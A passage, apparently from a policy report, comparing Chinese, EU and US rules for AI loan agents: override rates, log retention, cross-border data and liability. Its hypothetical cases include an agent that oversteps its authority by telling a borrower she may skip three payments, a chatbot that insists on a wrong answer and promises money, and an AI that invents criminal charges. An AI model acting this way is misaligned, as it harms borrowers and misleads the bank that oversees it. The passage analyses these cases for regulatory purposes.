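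An approval recorded without a reason shows little more than that someone clicked a button. Drop-down menus of reasons help only if the choices are specific, because busy officers will pick "other" or the first item on the list. Letting the agent draft the officer's reason is worse, because the text will be fluent and plausible, but an inspector will learn nothing from it about what the officer thought.

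Some banks will keep good records that nobody reads. *Article 14 at runtime* rightly says that neither an unread log file nor a dashboard of monthly averages amounts to effective oversight. Anthropic, for example, had records of the false murder tip long before anyone noticed it. Someone should have the job of reading a sample of overrides each month and reporting what has changed as a result.

### What an override rate can show

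The override rate is the share of an agent's proposals that people change. A low rate can mean that the agent is rarely wrong or that reviewers rarely notice its errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent at one bank proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 20 are wrong. Careful officers catch 90% of the errors, so they override 18 refusals and two wrong ones go out. At another bank, 180 of the 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong, but inattentive officers catch only 10% of the errors. They also override 18 refusals, and 162 wrong ones go out.

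Both banks would report a rate of 1.8%. A second officer at each bank could reveal the difference between them by reassessing 100 randomly chosen accepted refusals without seeing the agent's proposals. If the officers catch every error, they will probably find none or one at the careful bank and about 16 at the other. Tests with planted errors, which AESIA recommends, would also reveal the difference.

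The 2011 passage on override rates warned about high rates but did not mention low ones, which suited a time when supervisors worried mainly about bad models. When agents are usually right, a low rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because reviewers may be accepting the agent's decisions out of automation bias.

A high override rate is more informative than a low one, but it doesn't prove that the agent is making bad decisions. The officers may be applying an older lending policy, or the control program may be sending them only difficult cases. If the program escalates 400 of 10,000 daily actions and officers override 120 of them, the override rate is 30% of escalated cases but 1.2% of all actions. The percentage is therefore of little use unless the report states which total it refers to.

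Averages also hide differences between people. If five officers handle equal numbers of cases, and one overrides 20% while the others override none, the average is 4%, which looks acceptable. The bank should find out whether the one officer is too generous or the other four have stopped reading. It should not set a target override rate, because officers who must reach 5% can reverse a few proposals at random.

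Loan outcomes can show whether the overrides were sound. Suppose officers approve 200 loans that the agent proposed to refuse, and 12 of the borrowers (6%) default, compared with 5% for loans the agent approved. The officers seem to have judged well, since with so few cases the gap may be chance. If 60 had defaulted, the agent would probably have been right about many of them. The bank can't test refusals that officers confirmed this way, because those applicants never received a loan from it, so it has to rely on second assessments.

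### How long to keep the records

A bank that wants to defend its decisions has reason to keep every record, but data protection law limits how long it can keep personal data. The GDPR allows companies to keep such data only as long as they need it for their purpose, and China's Personal Information Protection Law calls for the shortest period necessary. Other rules instead require companies to keep records for a minimum period.

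| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| EU: logs of a high-risk system | Six months, subject to other law |
| EU: technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| China: network logs | Six months |
| China: impact assessment and record of processing | Three years |
| US: consumer loan application, information used and notice | 25 months after the bank notifies the applicant |

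The minimum retention period may be too short for the bank to defend itself in court. Borrowers in the United States generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a bank that deletes its records after 25 months may have no evidence left to present. Under the GDPR, a possible lawsuit can also justify longer storage, but the bank has to explain why it needs each kind of data and can't keep all of it just in case someone sues.

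The bank can reduce the conflict by setting a separate retention period for each field. It may need to keep the decision, the authority in force and the officer's reason for years, but it can often delete copies of payslips sooner, once the longest legal minimum has passed. It does not need names or account numbers to study override rates. When the bank deletes data, it also has to delete the copies an agent created while working. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's data governance may cover prompts, outputs and logs as well as the data it gave the system.

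Deleting an entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain, so the bank can store the personal data elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the chain. When the bank deletes the data, the chain remains intact and nobody can read the payslip from it. However, someone could guess a short entry such as "refused" and check whether the fingerprint matches. Adding a random value to the data before computing the fingerprint prevents this, provided the bank deletes that value along with the data.

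The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning probably applies to an officer's comments on a borrower in the reason field, so the borrower could ask for a copy. Officers who know this may write less, or more carefully. The bank should tell them to describe the evidence, as in "second employer left out", and not to record what a borrower has confided about an illness unless the decision depends on it.

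The records also contain data about the officers. Logging how long each officer spends on a case would help the bank find careless reviews, but it is also staff surveillance, and in some EU countries the bank must get the works council's agreement first. Team-wide figures would intrude less, but the bank could not use them to identify officers who were no longer reading the cases.

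## Running one agent under all three sets of rules

A bank that lends in China, the EU and the US can run its loan agent on the same model and control program everywhere, but it can't use the same permissions in all three. The rules differ greatly when the agent refuses a loan or sends a record abroad, but only slightly when it answers a question or refunds a small fee.

### The loan agent, action by action

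In the table, "law" means a binding rule, "guidance" means a Chinese policy document or an American supervisory text, and "inference" means an interpretation not stated outright in any text. The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act start to apply to this agent in December 2027.

| Action | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Label on AI-written text (law); no approval needed (inference) | Notice that the borrower is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious (law) | No misleading answers (law); purpose and limits in writing (guidance) |
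| Fetch payslips | Borrower's authorisation (guidance); separate consent if the data count as sensitive (law) | A legal basis, and no more data than necessary (law) | Security for customer data (law); a list of what the agent may access (guidance) |
| Move a repayment date | User-authorised, because she asked for it (inference) | Overseer able to reverse it, if the same system assesses credit (law) | Limits that reflect how easily the bank can undo the change (guidance) |
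| Refund a late fee | Autonomous up to the bank's limit (inference); no unreasonable differences between customers (law) | As for repayment dates (law) | Documented limits and a point for suspension (guidance) |
| Approve a loan | Manual review in cases the bank defines (law) | Approval only if she is likely to repay (law); overseer able to reverse it (law) | Prudent underwriting (law); human review in proportion to the possible harm (guidance) |
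| Refuse a loan | Explanation, and a right to reject a purely automated decision (law) | No refusal by machine alone without an exception (law); review by a person on request (law) | Specific reasons, normally within 30 days (law); human review if the bank chooses it (guidance) |
| Stop halfway through a case | Ability to intercept and block (guidance) | Halt in a safe state (law) | A tested plan for suspending the agent (guidance) |

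Some of the binding rules come from banking law that doesn't specifically address agents, so a compliance team that searched only for texts about AI would miss them. China's 2020 rules on banks' internet loans require a bank to back up automatic approval with manual review and to define what triggers that review. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, lets a borrower demand human review of a credit assessment that involved automated processing.

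The Implementation Opinions leave open whether the agent may decide loan applications. In Geopolitechs' translation, point 21 encourages agents that improve "risk identification in credit approval". An agent can do that by flagging risky applications for a loan officer to decide, so the bank can't read point 21 as permission to automate refusals.

### Three ways to classify one agent

China's opinions sort an agent's decisions into categories, the EU's AI Act classifies systems by purpose, and US examiners look at how a bank uses a system. The same change to an agent can therefore have a large effect under one set of rules and almost none under another.

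If the bank raises the agent's refund limit from $40 to $400, the agent's class under the AI Act stays the same because its purpose hasn't changed. An American examiner may ask whether the bank has reconsidered the agent's risk rating. In China, the bank would have to check whether the larger refunds still fall within the authority it had given the agent.

The bank could instead let refusals go out without a loan officer's approval. The system would still be high-risk in the EU, but each refusal would become a solely automated decision under the GDPR. In China, borrowers would gain the right to reject such decisions. In the US, transferring more agency to the agent may call for a higher rating and closer monitoring.

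The bank therefore can't translate a category from one set of rules into another. "User-authorised" does not correspond to "low-risk", and a high-risk system in the EU can make many decisions that would count as autonomous in China. The bank's register should list each action, with the system's purpose and the American risk rating beside it. When somebody proposes a change, the compliance team can then check all three entries at once.

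### A loan the customer wants and the loan officer refuses

A borrower applies for a $9,000 loan. The agent proposes approving it, but a loan officer notices that the borrower has two other applications pending and refuses it. The borrower still wants the money and thinks the agent's proposal was right.

Formally, the Chinese opinions give the final say to the user, the AI Act gives it to the overseer whom the deployer has appointed, and an American bank gives it to whichever employee it has made accountable. A borrower in Shanghai who counts herself as the agent's user might therefore conclude that she can overrule the loan officer.

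A loan applicant can't use the user's final say to make a bank lend to her, because it is a power over what an agent does on her behalf. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, described it to Ma and Zhang as a right to veto the agent's decisions. She may withdraw her application, or turn down an offer that her phone assistant was about to accept, whatever the bank would prefer.

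In all three places, then, the borrower goes without the loan. Her position differs in what she can do next.

Because a person made this decision, her right to reject an automated decision no longer helps her in China, and neither does the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions in the EU. But the assessment involved automated processing, so in the EU the Consumer Credit Directive lets her give her side and have the bank review both the assessment and the refusal. If the review confirms that she is unlikely to repay, the bank must not lend to her. In the US she is entitled to the specific reasons for the refusal, but federal law gives her no general right to a second human review.

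The borrower therefore loses a right in China because of the officer's override, but keeps one in the EU. A bank that wants one procedure could offer every refused borrower a review by a second officer, which would satisfy the EU rule and cost little if few people ask. If the bank tells borrowers in any country that they have "the final decision", it should also say what that decision is about.

### One strict design, national settings or withdrawal

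The simplest strategy is to find the strictest rule on each point and follow it everywhere. The bank trains its staff once, tests one version of the agent and has a single procedure to show inspectors. But it also pays for precautions in places that don't require them.

As an invented example, suppose the bank receives 1,000 loan applications a day, 600 in the US, 300 in the EU and 100 in China, and the agent proposes to refuse 40% of them. A loan officer needs ten minutes to review a refusal. Reviewing all 400 takes 4,000 minutes a day, or six hours and forty minutes each for ten officers. If the bank reviews only the 160 refusals in the EU and China, it needs four officers working the same hours.

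Letting the rules vary by country would save the bank six officers in this example, but it would have to test each new version of the agent under both settings. If the extra testing takes 30 staff days a month, it occupies about one and a half employees, which leaves a net saving of about four and a half. A lender with a tenth of the applications would save only 0.6 of an officer and would probably need as much testing, so it would do better with the single strict design.

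Skipping reviews is cheaper for the bank but harms some American applicants. If 2% of their 240 daily refusals are wrong and a review would have caught 70% of those errors, about three people a day lose a loan they would have received after a review. US supervisors largely leave the choice to the bank, which should be aware of this harm when it decides.

Country settings also need a reliable way to tell which country's rules apply. The server's location and the borrower's nationality are both poor guides. A French borrower who moves to New York in the middle of an application, for example, may be subject to both EU and US rules. The control program should then use the stricter setting until a person has checked which rules apply. Point 38 of the Implementation Opinions supports adapting agents to local laws and customs abroad, which suggests that China expects some adaptation of this kind.

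The last strategy is to withdraw the function. The Chinese chatbot apps Doubao and Qwen did this in July when they closed their personalised agents, although an observer quoted by Ma and Zhang thought weak commercial prospects may also have played a part. Doubao let users view and export their conversations after the closure and said it would delete all related data on 15 October. A bank could not delete its data so quickly, because it must keep loan records for years after it withdraws the agent that made them.

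The bank could withdraw only part of the agent's authority in the EU, taking away its power to refuse loans but letting it go on collecting payslips. Borrowers there would wait longer for an answer, perhaps until the next working day, and the bank would need staff for work it had meant to automate.

### When no rule is the strictest

Following the strictest rule works when the rules differ only in how much they require of the same thing. A stop button that satisfies the AI Act will also satisfy an American examiner. But some duties conflict, and then there is no strictest rule to follow.

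The most familiar conflict is over record-keeping. Keeping a loan file longer is safer under American lending law but riskier under European and Chinese data protection law.

Testing for discrimination is harder. To find out whether the agent refuses too many applicants from one ethnic group, the bank needs to know or estimate which applicants belong to that group. EU law lets companies use data on ethnic origin to detect bias in AI, in limited circumstances and with safeguards. In the US, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking consumer loan applicants about their race or national origin, except in a qualifying self-test, so a question the bank adds to its EU application form to detect bias could be illegal on its US form.

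The rules also conflict over disclosure. When OCC examiners write to a bank about a fault in its agent, their findings are confidential, and the bank generally needs the OCC's permission to share them. The same fault might be a serious incident that the bank must report to an authority in the EU. The bank can report the facts from its own logs but should not attach the examiners' letter.

A sensible bank will probably mix the strategies. It can build the technical controls once, to the highest standard it needs anywhere. These include caps on refunds, a separate account for each agent, the log and a way to stop the agent. Human review, data collection and retention should vary by country. The bank should withdraw only the actions that it can't make lawful or safe at a reasonable cost.

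### An agent whose task crosses a border

So far, each borrower and her data have been in the same place. Suppose instead that a woman in Lyon applies for a loan a month after leaving a job in Shanghai. The bank's European agent needs her Chinese pay records, which the Shanghai office holds, and its model runs on a supplier's servers in Virginia.

The agent first asks the Shanghai agent for the records. This request sends her name and the fact that she wants a loan from the EU to China. The GDPR allows that transfer only on a legal ground, such as contract clauses approved by the Commission. The Shanghai agent then sends the payslips to France. China's 2024 rules on data exports exempt transfers that are necessary for a contract with the person concerned, and her loan application may well qualify. Finally, the control program sends the payslips to Virginia for the model to read, which is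 another transfer out of the EU.

A data agreement between the EU and the US covers American companies that certify their compliance. Banks generally can't join because the Federal Trade Commission doesn't supervise them, but the model's supplier may be able to. The bank could therefore find it easier to send a French payslip to the supplier than to its own head office.

The three transfers may take two seconds, and no employee sees them. A clerk who had to email Shanghai might have asked whether this was allowed. Instead, the control program has to check where each tool keeps its data before the tool runs. It can also limit the data sent. If the European agent asks only whether the applicant earned more than a stated amount in each of the past 12 months, the reply from Shanghai can be a yes or no, and the payslips can stay there.

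Limits on authority can get lost in the same way. Suppose the bank lets its American agent refuse loans on its own, and the European agent hands it the difficult part of the Lyon application. The American agent returns a refusal, and the European agent forwards it to the borrower. Each agent did what it was allowed to do in its own region, but the process skipped the loan officer that European borrowers are supposed to get. To prevent this, the European agent should pass on its limits with the task, so that the American agent can only propose a refusal.

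Logs raise the problem of data transfers on a larger scale, because head office will want all of them. Letting staff abroad read a log can count as a transfer even if the file never moves. In 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, largely because employees in China had remote access to European users' data without adequate protection.

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has also limited access from China to bulk data about Americans. Financial data counts as bulk starting at 10,000 people. The rule exempts transfers that are an ordinary part of financial services, so a payment instruction to Shanghai should be allowed. Giving a Chinese contractor the American agent's full log might not be, unless the bank meets specified security requirements.

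Chinese law requires official approval before a company gives data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body. An OCC examiner who asks for the Shanghai agent's log may have to wait for that approval.

The bank can reduce these conflicts by keeping each log in the country where the agent acted, in a common format. Local staff can then run the same analysis in each country and send head office the totals. Even totals can reveal personal information. If a report lists one refusal in the Lyon branch on Tuesday, a colleague who knows the applicant could work out who was refused.

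### Who pays when the agent exceeds its authority

Suppose the loan agent is allowed to move a repayment date by up to 14 days, but it tells a borrower that she can skip her next three monthly payments. She believes it and spends the money. The bank charges her late fees and reports her as in arrears, and another lender then turns her down for a mortgage.

In the US, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The borrower can therefore argue that the bank agreed to the three months. The bank may reply that her loan contract allows changes only in writing from an officer, and a court would probably consider whether she had good reason to rely on the message. For claims outside contract, Zhao notes that the US has no nationwide liability standard for AI and that courts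 apply state law case by case. Zhao's example is a California jury's finding in March 2026 that Meta had designed Instagram negligently.

A Chinese court has already ruled on a chatbot's promise. A user asked about university admissions and received the wrong address for a campus. According to Liang, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* reports that the court held that AI has no legal status of its own and can't make a binding declaration. The court also held that, in the circumstances of the case, the promise did not count as the provider's.

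This may not protect the bank. The chatbot answered questions for the general public, and nobody had presented it as able to give away money, but the bank tells borrowers to use its loan agent to change their repayments. A Chinese court could reasonably treat what the agent says about repayments as the bank's own statement, though none appears to have decided such a case yet.

Even without a binding promise, the bank may have to pay for the harm. The Supreme People's Court's opinion of 7 September 2026 makes fault the normal test in AI cases. Under Article 3, judges should weigh the setting in which the AI is used and its autonomy, transparency and risks. They should also weigh what developers and providers did, and technically could have done, to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

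The bank would do badly on several of these points. It knew that the agent talked to borrowers about dates, and its control program could have blocked a change of more than 14 days. A program that checks only tool requests would still have missed the message, because the agent wrote something untrue without changing anything in the loan system.

Sun Haoliang, a law professor, explains in *规则转译* (2026) that high-risk uses such as medicine and finance raise the provider's duty of care but do not change the basis of liability, so the borrower must normally still show fault. Personal data is an exception, because the Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault and the company must disprove it. If the agent had sent her payslips to a stranger, she would have an easier case than she has over the three months.

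A Chinese provider was also held liable after its AI invented criminal charges against someone, according to the court newspaper's account of the drafting (2026). During the drafting, the Court's judicial committee insisted that companies can't take profits without responsibility. It did not rule out holding a provider jointly liable for its users' obvious infringements, even if nobody has complained. More relevant to the bank's fee refunds, *以人为本智能向善* (2026), in the same newspaper, reports that the Court tells judges to hold businesses liable in tort if their algorithms cause harm by giving customers unreasonably different terms.

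The EU has gone further towards liability without fault, but mostly for other kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers damage from a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The damage must be an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data. Purely financial loss and discrimination on its own do not qualify. The borrower with the arrears would have to rely on national contract law, or on the GDPR if the bank reported inaccurate data about her. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

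The phone assistant is a better test of the new directive. If it permanently deletes a user's family photographs when she asked it to delete messages from shops, she has lost private data and could claim from the maker without proving carelessness. For China, Sun places AI with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, under product liability and generative AI under fault-based liability. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) likewise reports a Hangzhou ruling that product liability does not apply to generative AI services. It is less clear which rule covers an assistant built into a phone.

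| Question | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent's promise bind the bank? | Open; a general chatbot's promise did not bind its provider | Depends on national contract law | Possibly, as a contract made through an electronic agent |
| Who pays for a wrongly refused loan? | The bank, if it was at fault | The bank, under national law or the GDPR | The bank, if it broke credit or discrimination law |
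| Who pays for deleted private photographs? | The provider, usually only if at fault | The maker, if the software was defective | Depends on the contract and state law |
| What if the company withholds its logs? | The court may presume the other side's claim | The court may presume that the product was defective | The court may impose sanctions |

The three sets of rules come closest to agreeing in the last row. A judge is likely to be less willing to believe a company that can't or won't produce its agent's records. In the US, courts can impose the harshest sanctions for lost electronic records only if the company intended to keep them from the other side, so an accidental gap in the log is less risky there than one that looks deliberate.

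None of these rules lets the bank blame the agent. The bank can try to recover its loss from the supplier, but that depends on the contract they signed beforehand. The contract should specify who pays if a new version of the model exceeds limits that the old one stayed within.

### Does it matter that the rules differ?

People who think divergence is harmful usually point to its cost. The invented figures above suggest that the cost is real and is heaviest for small lenders, which have fewer applications to spread the cost of extra testing across. Some companies do hold products back. Apple did not bring its AI features to iPhones in the EU until April 2025 and blamed EU competition rules for the delay, though it had an interest in blaming them because it was in a dispute with the regulator.

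Research on older rules gives a rough idea of the scale. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) estimated that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. However, these figures measure the effect of one demanding law, not differences between countries' laws. If every country had adopted the GDPR on the same day, the rules would have been identical, but the losses might well have been greater.

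Gaps between the systems are easier to demonstrate because they follow from the texts. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a supplier whose model wrongly refuses borrowers in Lyon because of their origin must report a serious incident to a European authority. The Act does not require the supplier to warn supervisors in Washington or Beijing, even though the same model may be refusing people in their countries for the same reason. Often only the bank sees the model's decisions in all three jurisdictions.

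The fear that agents will move to places with lax rules has some support from banking. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma found strong evidence that banks had moved funds to markets with fewer regulations. The effect was much stronger where the receiving country had solid property and creditor rights. No comparable study of AI agents appears to exist. Consumer lending is also harder to move than capital. The AI Act and China's data law apply based on where the borrower is, so a bank gains little by running its agent from a lenient country if its customers live in strict ones.

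Incompatible agents are still mainly a prediction. Geopolitechs warns that separate Chinese and American agent ecosystems could split AI much as national controls have splintered the internet. But the same commentary contains evidence against a split. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, has started an industry association for agent standards that is open to Chinese companies, and Huawei and Lenovo have joined.

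Engineers can often build a translator between two protocols, but limits on an agent's authority may be lost in translation. Suppose a Chinese assistant has permission until Sunday to buy one filter for at most 150 yuan. It passes the order to a foreign shop's agent, whose protocol has a field for the price but none for the expiry date. The order would still go through on Monday, after the permission had expired.

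The case for different rules is that nobody yet knows which ones work. American states created an unplanned experiment of this kind when they passed laws at different times requiring companies to disclose data breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) used the different dates to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. If all the states had acted at once, the researchers would have had no states without a law for comparison.

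Comparing China, the EU and the US is a much weaker experiment. They differ in their banks, courts and borrowers as well as in their rules on agents, so a lower rate of wrongful refusals in one place could have many explanations. They also don't collect the same figures. None of the three requires banks to publish how many of an agent's refusals people later overturn, which would be a natural first figure to compare.

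Singapore published a framework for agents in January 2026, four months before China's. The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls Singapore's approach bottom-up and China's top-down, because China's document sets priorities for 19 fields of use. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, since a government body wrote Singapore's framework too, but the two documents do give companies different starting points.

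On the present evidence, the chance to learn from different rules is a good reason to tolerate them where the right answer is unknown, such as which refusals a person should review. It is a weak reason to have different formats for an agent's identity, its permissions or an incident report, because countries learn nothing from logs that inspectors elsewhere can't read and can hardly compare their results without common formats.

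### Work on common ground

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, from assigning responsibility to checking risks. China has adopted it as a recommended national standard. A bank can obtain one certificate and show it in China, the European Union and the United States. The certificate would help with general questions about governance, but it doesn't prove that the loan agent meets the EU's AI Act, because it covers the organisation and not the agent.

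Agent identity is a promising subject for a shared format because both China and the US are working on it. China's June 2026 standard on connecting agents includes identity codes. In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST launched an initiative on agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper discusses how companies could apply existing tools such as OAuth, a widely used way to give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. OAuth could solve much of the trouble American banks have with customers' agents, because a bank could see that a login came from an agent and what the customer had allowed it to do.

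A code in a national register identifies the agent, while an OAuth-style permission describes what someone has let it do. The bank needs both, and a permission could contain the code. It would be harder to agree on who runs the register and which governments may search it.

In a speech on 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement among countries that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China, the EU and the US all belong to the G20.

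The sentence on human control should be the easiest part for China, the European Union and the United States to sign, because each can already claim to comply with it. The borrower in Shanghai, the overseer in Lyon and the accountable manager in New York are all human. The bank would gain more from the part on incidents if it led to a single report that supervisors in all three places accepted.
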